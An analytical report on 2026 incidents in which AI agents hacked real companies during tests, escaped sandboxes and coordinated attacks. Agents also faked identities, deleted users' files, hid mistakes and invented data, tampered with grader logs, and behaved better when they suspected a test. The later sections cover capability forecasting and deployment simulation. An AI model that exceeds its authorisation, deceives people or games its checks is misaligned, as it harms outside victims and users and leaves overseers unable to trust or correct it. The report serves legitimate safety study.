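OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the search found Claude models had broken into real systems as early as April, without Anthropic's knowledge. In each case Anthropic had given the model a fictional target. One target shared its name with a real company, and the model broke into the real company and took several hundred rows of production data. Another model uploaded malware to a public registry of Python software. A security company downloaded the malware, which then stole credentials from the company.

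Anthropic's review with the security lab Irregular identified three affected organisations. PBS reported that two of them had told Anthropic they had not detected the activity, and that the company was still trying to reach the third. On this description, the case of the shared name looks like mistaken identity, since the model carried out roughly the attack it was instructed to, but on the wrong company. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, an agent's reasoning described attacking an outside service as "arguably unauthorized" and weighed this against the goal of solving the task. A mistaken attack does the same damage, though, and training a model only to respect boundaries it recognises will not prevent one.

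The AI Security Institute published findings on 4 August from tests of Claude Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models took 19 actions aimed at hacking third parties. The models also created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*.

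A person familiar with the tests told Axios that the sandboxes had internet access on purpose, to give evaluators a realistic picture of the models' abilities. This means that not all of these models had escaped from isolation. The organisations involved had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each had different expectations of how the tests would run. Axios also reports that an OpenAI model tested by Irregular was involved in an incident closely resembling Anthropic's.

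Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems during testing before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) finds a common pattern in the disclosures from the three companies and the British researchers: models given a cybersecurity problem went outside the test and tried to cheat.

CTech carried a report that OpenAI had found earlier, undisclosed containment incidents, and outside researchers traced OpenAI's agents to more websites, including a teacher's chemistry wiki. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes later accounts in which both companies blamed minor operational mistakes that had allowed internet access, as well as tasks that were too hard or impossible.

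Observers disagree about how much these incidents reveal about the models rather than the people testing them. Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had deliberately relaxed the safeguards and that the models were still trying to complete their assigned tests. Experts told Axios that preventable weaknesses in the test environments were to blame. Higgins (2026) goes further in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, arguing that OpenAI had restricted its agents badly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server, without cheating or hacking. Higgins also argues that commentators too readily accepted an industry story about powerful AI.

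Because the safeguards were relaxed, the incidents are not a good measure of how Claude or ChatGPT behaves with customers. The attacks were not artificial, though, since the victims were real companies and developers routinely run tests like these. Weak restrictions also explain only how an agent could reach Hugging Face, not why some agents declined while others with the same access went ahead after writing that they probably shouldn't. It is hard to call that anything other than hacking. Higgins's warning about company narratives is more persuasive, since nearly all the public evidence about causes comes from OpenAI or from what it chose to show. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises.

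### Lost files and hidden mistakes

Outside cybersecurity tests, users reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files and, in some cases, entire working databases without consent. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in its AI incident register, attributes the losses to the model misinterpreting users' instructions and permissions. The entry describes significant harm to users and businesses worldwide, but it is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, so it is better evidence that the deletions happened than of their scale.

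These deletions suggest that serious failures can happen even when a developer has not switched protections off, since the people who lost data were customers using a released product. It was also hard for them to limit the damage, because an agent needs some ability to change files to be useful, and a user who approves every command loses much of the benefit.

OpenAI had warned of the risk beforehand. A warning in a system card helps customers who read it and keep backups, but the fault may still surprise everyone else.

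On 16 September OpenAI published six reports on what it called "unexpected or concerning" behaviour from the preceding six months, along with a procedure for tracking and disclosing such cases (OpenAI, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*). The reports include cases of models hiding their mistakes and making up data (Constantin, 2026, *Not solved*). The procedure also covers models that act without authorisation, coordinate with other models or evade oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*.

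Invented data and hidden mistakes attract less attention than a break-in, but they may be harder for a user to discover. Someone will notice a deleted database the next time they need it. But if an agent fills a gap in a spreadsheet with plausible numbers and reports that the work is complete, the user has to check the original source to find out, which is the work they used the agent to avoid.

### Counting the incidents

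Individual cases show that unexpected behaviour can happen. Several groups have tried to measure how common it is, but each has counted something different.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. METR compiled it for a risk report covering February and March 2026, and by June it had 44 entries. It leaves out tests that researchers designed to provoke misbehaviour. Eighteen of the incidents came from METR's own tests of what models can do, 24 from public documents, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes that most of the public cases happened during real use.

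METR scores each incident for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would take to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for an agent that stays within the bounds of its task, and the highest is for one that resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A Claude model then ranks the incidents within each tier.

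Twenty-five incidents involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. The agent did not effectively disable a monitor or erase evidence from its logs in any of the 25. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if someone had applied it. The later Hugging Face incident fits this pattern. Routine monitoring did not catch it because OpenAI had not switched it on. The agents tried to tamper with their outputs and message logs to fool the automatic grader, but OpenAI found that these attempts did not alter the logs that its graders and monitors use.

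The total of 44 incidents does not show how often such behaviour occurs. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and included only those it considered most interesting. Twenty-one of the public incidents came from Anthropic's system cards, 13 of them concerning a single model, Mythos Preview, while only three came from OpenAI. A company that publishes detailed accounts of its models' faults will dominate such a list even if its models behave no worse than others. METR also says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

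In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London collected cases from users to avoid relying on companies. They searched the social network X for posts that combined terms for AI with terms for scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. They kept only posts with a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation, such as one complaining that "Opus lies to Gemini because it's refusing to transcribe a video". After an initial screening, they scored each case out of nine, counted those that scored at least five, and merged duplicates.

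This produced 698 incidents from more than 183,420 transcripts posted between October 2025 and March 2026. The study calls many of them "scheming-related", a category that includes agents openly ignoring instructions as well as agents hiding what they are doing. The researchers found models lying to users, getting around safeguards and pursuing goals in harmful ways. Some coding agents bypassed protections against deleting files, months before the complaints about Sol. None of the incidents was catastrophic.

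Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.38%, but this is not the share of AI conversations that go wrong. The transcripts are far from typical because the researchers searched for posts about scheming, and people rarely post screenshots of an AI working normally. Selection can also make the figure too low. Users can't report a deception they never notice, so the most successful deceptions are the most likely to be missing. People can also fake screenshots, although the researchers consider links to shared conversations safe from tampering.

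The trend may be more informative than the total. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Incidents per post therefore almost tripled, so growing interest in the subject is unlikely to explain the whole increase. But if the number of people running AI agents also roughly tripled over those six months, the models could have been misbehaving at a constant rate. Settling this would require figures on total use, which the developers hold.

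Developers are more likely to learn of unexpected behaviour in their own models when it is easy to spot. An OpenAI model built for long tasks left its sandbox to submit finished work in public, which made the escape obvious. The newsletter thezvi points out that models might also escape for other reasons without anyone discovering it.

In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test, of which about 1,200 found the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). If there were 20,000 agents in all, 6% found the board and 3.5% joined the attack. If there were 60,000, the figures would be 2% and a little over 1%. It is more worrying that more than half of the agents that found the board went on to join the attack, a proportion that doesn't depend on the unknown total.

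Even so, a percentage of agents is a poor guide to what would happen in another test. The 700 agents did not decide independently, because they shared tools and messages, and a single agent had started the board. The number might have been close to zero without that agent, or much higher if the test had run a few more days. The AI Security Institute's count of 19 actions is also hard to interpret, because one agent can take many actions, so the same count could come from 19 runs or from two.

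### Which behaviour was new

Many people outside OpenAI had expected something like the Hugging Face incident. Fortune (2026) noted that safety researchers and policy analysts had been warning for years. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers described it as the first real instance of a loss of control that researchers had long worried about. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* calls it a "textbook-perfect" example of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. OpenAI had written about reward hacking a decade earlier, describing a game-playing agent that repeatedly collected the same targets instead of finishing a boat race.

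The forecasters deserve credit for predicting reward hacking, attempts to get out of a test and the pursuit of access to other systems, which all appeared much as they had described. But the forecast did not include a date, a model or a frequency, so it would have been little help to the on-call staff at OpenAI who had to decide on 27 June whether to stop a run. A more specific prediction, that agents that had built one message board would build another after the first disappeared, was available to OpenAI by early July and would have been far more useful.

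The agents' coordination came closest to being a new kind of behaviour. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated collective of agents attacking without authorisation, and its precautions suggest that it had not planned for one. It had tried to isolate each agent from the internet, but for convenience it gave many of them the same credentials to the same package service. By July the coordination was not entirely unexpected, because a team inside the company had seen agents using a message board in May, but its severity was. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and judged it orders of magnitude larger and more complex than earlier documented cases of misalignment.

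Anthropic's incidents were less surprising in kind, because it had asked its models to break into something. Its mistake was in the test setup, which allowed a supposedly fictional company to turn out to be a real one, and it learned of the earliest attack about three months late. The fake identities in the AI Security Institute's tests are harder to classify. Deception was already common in METR's catalogue, but mostly by agents hiding their actions from their own users. Deceiving strangers into helping with an attack extends that behaviour to people who had never agreed to deal with an AI.

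The hidden mistakes and invented data described in OpenAI's September reports are a familiar problem. Models were already making up facts in 2022, when Anthropic's assistant invented details of other systems' offences. The same behaviour can do more harm in an agent with access to real files and accounts, because its user may act on the result without seeing any of the steps that produced it.

GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions surprised its developer least, because OpenAI had warned of this kind of failure. But a business deciding whether to give the model access to a live database would also need to know how often to expect such deletions.

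## Forecasting what the next model will be able to do

Developers have to start planning safeguards for a new model before they have a model to test. They can most confidently forecast the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. It is much harder to predict from the loss what the model will be able to do.

### Scaling laws

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss at that step is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to "chocolate", which is 0 for a probability of 100%, 0.69 for 50%, and 2.30 for 10%. The model's loss on a text, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these losses over all the tokens.

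A scaling law relates this loss to the computing power that went into training:

L(C) = L∞ + a × C^(−b)

L(C) is the loss of a model trained with C arithmetic operations. L∞ is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant a sets how far above L∞ small models start, and b sets how quickly the loss falls toward L∞ as C increases. To forecast a larger model's loss, a developer trains several small models, finds the values of L∞, a and b that best fit their losses, and calculates L(C) for the number of operations it plans to use.

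Suppose the floor is 1.0, the smallest model has a loss of 2.0, and the exponent b is 0.1. Every tenfold increase in computing then multiplies the gap above the floor by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79. Models with 10, 100 and 1,000 times the computing should reach losses of 1.79, 1.63 and 1.50, and one with 10,000 times should reach 1.40. According to *Scaling Laws*, a chapter of an online book, this pattern holds over many orders of magnitude, and developers rely on it when they commit a year of computing to a large model.

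The best-known demonstration of such forecasting is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and fitted a curve to their losses on internal code excluded from the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using results from that run, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve. OpenAI also accurately forecast how well GPT-4 would solve a set of short programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

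The same report contains a case where extrapolation would have failed. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise when it was made, regardless of the outcome. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on this task than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did very well.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper lists dozens of examples, including arithmetic and unscrambling words, in which accuracy stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. If abilities do appear this way, testing small models gives no warning of which abilities a larger one will have.

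Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often comes from the scoring. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores, which give credit only for picking the right option or for matching the right answer exactly.

Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and every token has to be right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then

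chance of a fully correct answer = p^20

| Accuracy on each token | Chance that all 20 are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Accuracy per token improves steadily here, but someone who sees only the right-hand column would think that the 80% model can't do the task and that the ability appeared later. A short test makes this mistake more likely, because a model with a success rate of about 1% has a 56% chance of scoring zero on 50 questions.

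Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the apparent jump in arithmetic ability between smaller and larger GPT-3 models depended on how it was measured. When they gave partial credit for answers that were nearly right, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, the smaller models did better than chance. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh scoring method.

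A developer can measure accuracy per token in small models, extrapolate it to a larger model, and calculate the larger model's success rate on a whole task. However, a small error in the extrapolated accuracy causes a large error in the forecast. If a task requires 20 correct tokens and the true accuracy is 95% per token, the model will succeed 36% of the time. A developer who estimated 93% would predict 23%, and one who estimated 97% would predict 54%.

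The argument also works less well for short answers. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest versions. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, accuracy per digit rose from about 43% to 93%. That increase is smaller than the tenfold rise in whole-answer accuracy, but it is still very large, and compounding doesn't explain it.

All-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter in practice. A password with one wrong character doesn't open anything, and an attack that fails at its last step does no damage. To the victim, the ability appeared suddenly, even if some underlying quantity rose smoothly for years. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many surprises were avoidable in principle, but a developer can look for a smooth measure of an ability only after it has thought of that ability.

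### Why compute and loss are imperfect guides

A scaling law describes one training recipe, so when researchers find a better one, the curve shifts and the old constants no longer apply. If a new method reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, then a training run of 10^26 operations now reaches the loss that used to require 3 × 10^26.

This has happened often enough to weaken training compute as a measure of capability. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a response to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than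 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model under state AI laws in California and New York. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding that threshold in a single run. Compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers also use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but we can tell little about a model from the size of its training run.

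Loss reflects these improvements in method, which is why Pachocki prefers it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers use loss as a shared measure of progress and agree on limits that they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. On code from OpenAI's own codebase, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. The models may split text into tokens differently, so small differences in loss mean little.

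Most of the improvement is very recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from GPT-4's loss to Astra's would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes less than one at the new rate. A forecast made at the end of 2025 by extending the trend over time would have been badly wrong. The scaling law may still have held, because it relates loss to training compute rather than to date. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI's chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute.

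Even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict what the model could do. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began at a loss of about 0.76, and expects further "transformative capabilities" at between 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had already reached 0.732 in November 2026, so at the 2026 rate of improvement, loss would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later. This forecast is fairly precise about timing but gives almost no detail about the capabilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

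Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan compares this loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, to estimate the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index can therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks. The table gives the figures 机器之心 reports for four OpenAI models.

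| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its own version of the index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

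Kaplan still considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to using it alone as a limit. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer under pressure could change its training in ways that raise the loss without harming the finished product. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including its general capability, its ability to evade monitors and how much it speeds up AI research.

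### Time horizons

METR measures finished models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model usually succeeds on short tasks and fails on long ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. A horizon of two hours means the model has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

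Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The growth over a year is

2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10

If this continues, the best models will have a horizon of about 270 hours a year later. If the doubling time lengthens to six months, it will be 108 hours. Both paths continue an exponential trend, and it can be hard to tell them apart from a year or so of data.

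The starting point is uncertain as well. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the November doubling time, progress from the low end of that interval to the high end would take more than a year. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR's set then had only 19 software tasks estimated to take a person longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so the set had too few hard tasks left to show how much more the model could do.

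In January 2026 Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the horizon on this measure would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March this looked much too low, and Cotra raised the estimate to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is far closer to the January forecast, but the task sets differ, so this doesn't settle which forecast was better. The revision shows how much one noisy result can change a forecast.

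A horizon also applies only to the kind of task that METR used. For its update, METR included work that needs more judgement, asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI likewise found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

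*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that time horizons are much shorter on real work. It compares estimates of the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time with data on research tasks inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. They were extrapolated from capability scores, so the comparison doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. But it does give good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do three days of any employee's work.

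### How forecasts have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts, including Todd's own, against 18 months of results. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

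| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at which models succeed 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
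| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers (median): about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also read low scores too literally. Near the bottom of a benchmark's range, going from 2% to 4% may take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects two more points each time will miss the steep part of the curve, which also appears in the 20-token example.

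The mathematics forecast was wrong for a different reason. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly in the belief that solving hard problems with known answers would be quite unlike having a new idea. Benchmark trends could not have shown whether this was true.

Some forecasts instead overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described very fast progress. In February 2026, two of its writers found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, but the best model got 74.5%. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP by now.

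Most of the misses in the table come from the same burst of progress in mathematics and programming, so they are closer to one large surprise than to five independent ones. The forecasts were also about the best model in the world by a certain date, whereas a developer preparing a release needs to predict what one particular model will be able to do. The developer has its own loss curves and small-scale tests for that model, which the forecasters in Todd's comparison did not have.

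### From capability to propensity

A good capability forecast narrows down what a model might do wrong. A model that can't find a security flaw won't break into a server through one, and a developer that expects its next model to have that ability can prepare tests and safeguards. But the forecast is very little help in predicting what the model will choose to do within those limits. Propensity is also hard to test because, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), models typically know when they are being tested and behave better when they are.

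Capability is also easier to extrapolate than propensity, because developers consistently train for it. Each new model gets more compute, better data and more practice at hard tasks, all of which raise its scores. Propensities depend more on particular choices, which can change from one model to the next. In Anthropic's experiments with ethical advice, for instance, rewriting the training examples was enough to change how often the same model misbehaved, but a forecast based on the model's size or pretraining loss would have been identical for both versions.

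The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether a stronger base model is safer. OpenAI's Pachocki worries that such models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Anthropic's Kaplan accepts this but thinks monitors will improve along with the models. He worries more that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a faulty reward in just one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the intended task.

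Kaplan's evidence comes from four Claude models post-trained at about the same time. In an automated audit where lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base model, scored 2.67. The trend is encouraging, but four models from one company is a small sample, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, so its lower score may be partly due to behaving well when it suspected a test.

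During a test of the research model's capabilities on ExploitGym, hundreds of its agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. A developer could have forecast the model's score exactly and still not have foreseen the attack.

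## Estimating how often a model will misbehave before it is released

Once a developer has trained a model, it can test the model directly instead of extrapolating from smaller ones. But most safety tests use prompts chosen to provoke failures, so they give little idea of how often customers will encounter failures.

### Why difficult prompts do not give a rate

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test set contains conversations that earlier models had handled badly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company introduced it because its models were already scoring close to the maximum on an easier set. On the harassment prompts, 21% of GPT-5.4's replies were unsafe. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, Williams and colleagues found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 replies, a rate more than 300 times lower.

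The test doesn't exaggerate every problem by the same factor, so OpenAI can't correct the scores by dividing them all by one number. For disallowed sexual content, the factor is only about 60, with 6.7% of replies unsafe on the test and 110.2 per 100,000 in use. Ranking the two problems by test score would put harassment far ahead, although sexual content was more common in use.

A real-world rate depends on how common each kind of conversation is:

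rate in use = (share of hard conversations × failure rate in them) + (share of ordinary conversations × failure rate in them)

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is as hard as the test prompts, and that the model fails in 20% of those and in one in 10,000 of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, the model would fail in about 20 hard ones and 10 ordinary ones, or 30 in total. The test measures only the 20% failure rate, not how rare hard conversations are or how often the model fails in ordinary ones, which produce a third of the failures.

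Such a test can also miss a change altogether. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both scored perfectly on the extremism prompts, but the real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4.

Williams and colleagues tried to convert the test scores into rates anyway. For each category of misbehaviour, they fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of the test score to the logarithm of the real rate in three earlier models, then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the test prompts about non-violent crime, so the predicted rate was 0.7 failures per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

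### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation avoids the conversion by starting from ordinary conversations. Call the model already in use Y and the unreleased candidate X. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4, Y was GPT-5.2, since there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. The method has five steps:

1. **Sample conversations.** The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with Y. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, which they call the prefix, and discard the rest.
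2. **Generate the next reply.** X answers the user's message in a set-up that resembles the real product as closely as possible.
3. **Look for new misbehaviour.** An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misalignment that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. **Estimate the rates.** The researchers settle the list and write grading instructions for each category, which they then leave unchanged. Another model applies the instructions to every reply. The share of replies it labels with category c is the forecast, r_c(X→Y).
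5. **Check the forecast.** If OpenAI releases X, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with it. This gives the realised rate, r_c(X).

The arrow points from the model that writes the new reply to the model whose conversations supply the prefixes. r(GPT-5.4→GPT-5.2) is the rate at which GPT-5.4 misbehaves when it continues conversations people had with GPT-5.2. If 200,000 such replies contain 20 cases of harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. Chance would typically move a count of 20 up or down by four or five, so even a perfect simulation would often be wrong by about a fifth.

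A random sample of conversations contains hard and easy ones in roughly their true proportions, and evaluators don't have to write new prompts for each kind of failure. The conversations are also realistic enough that the model shows about as few signs of test awareness as it does in actual use.

The main simplification is that the simulation covers only one reply. Y wrote any earlier replies in the prefix, so X continues a conversation partly shaped by its predecessor, and the user never responds to what X writes. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but this did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

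### How well the forecasts did

To test the method, Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and roughly 200,000 with each of three earlier models. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding sessions and conversations with attached files, so the rates describe ordinary consumer chat. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, and most of the other nine were kinds of misalignment, such as claiming to have finished a task when the model had not. They used GPT-5 Thinking as the grader.

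The researchers filed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 publicly in advance, so that they could not adjust them to fit the results. They filed one set on 6 March, before the release, and another on 20 April, after making the simulation more realistic. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The paper mainly analyses the April forecasts, which came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model. The researchers made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

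The simplest question for a developer is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Nine kinds of disallowed content had both a simulated rate and a Challenging Prompts score, which gave 27 cases across the study's three changes of model. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). When the researchers included the other categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of changes that large.

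The gap between the simulation's 92% and the 54% for Challenging Prompts is partly due to extremism. Three of the six Challenging Prompts errors were in that category, where every model scored perfectly, so the test could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation is right in nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven out of ten. The simulation still does better, but ten cases is a very small sample.

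Williams and colleagues also compared forecast and actual rates across all 20 categories and three releases. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the rate is high or low. But some misbehaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any method that distinguishes the common ones from the rare ones will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

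The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
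| Presenting facts the model believes are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method worked best at forecasting the rate for tool results, which more than tripled between the two models, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. For emotional reliance, a developer using the forecast would have expected little change, but the rate rose to two and a half times its earlier level.

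Overall, the simulation did not beat the assumption that the old rates would continue. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The score for each category was

−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate and q the actual one. The score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. Common misbehaviours have the most influence on the average, so a few categories decided the result. Without the category for false facts, the simulation would have won, and without the one for tool results, it would have lost by much more.

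Correcting a typing error also changed the outcome. The researchers had entered GPT-5.2's rate for false facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rates seem less predictive than they were. The corrected April forecasts narrowly beat Challenging Prompts. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, did not clearly beat either alternative.

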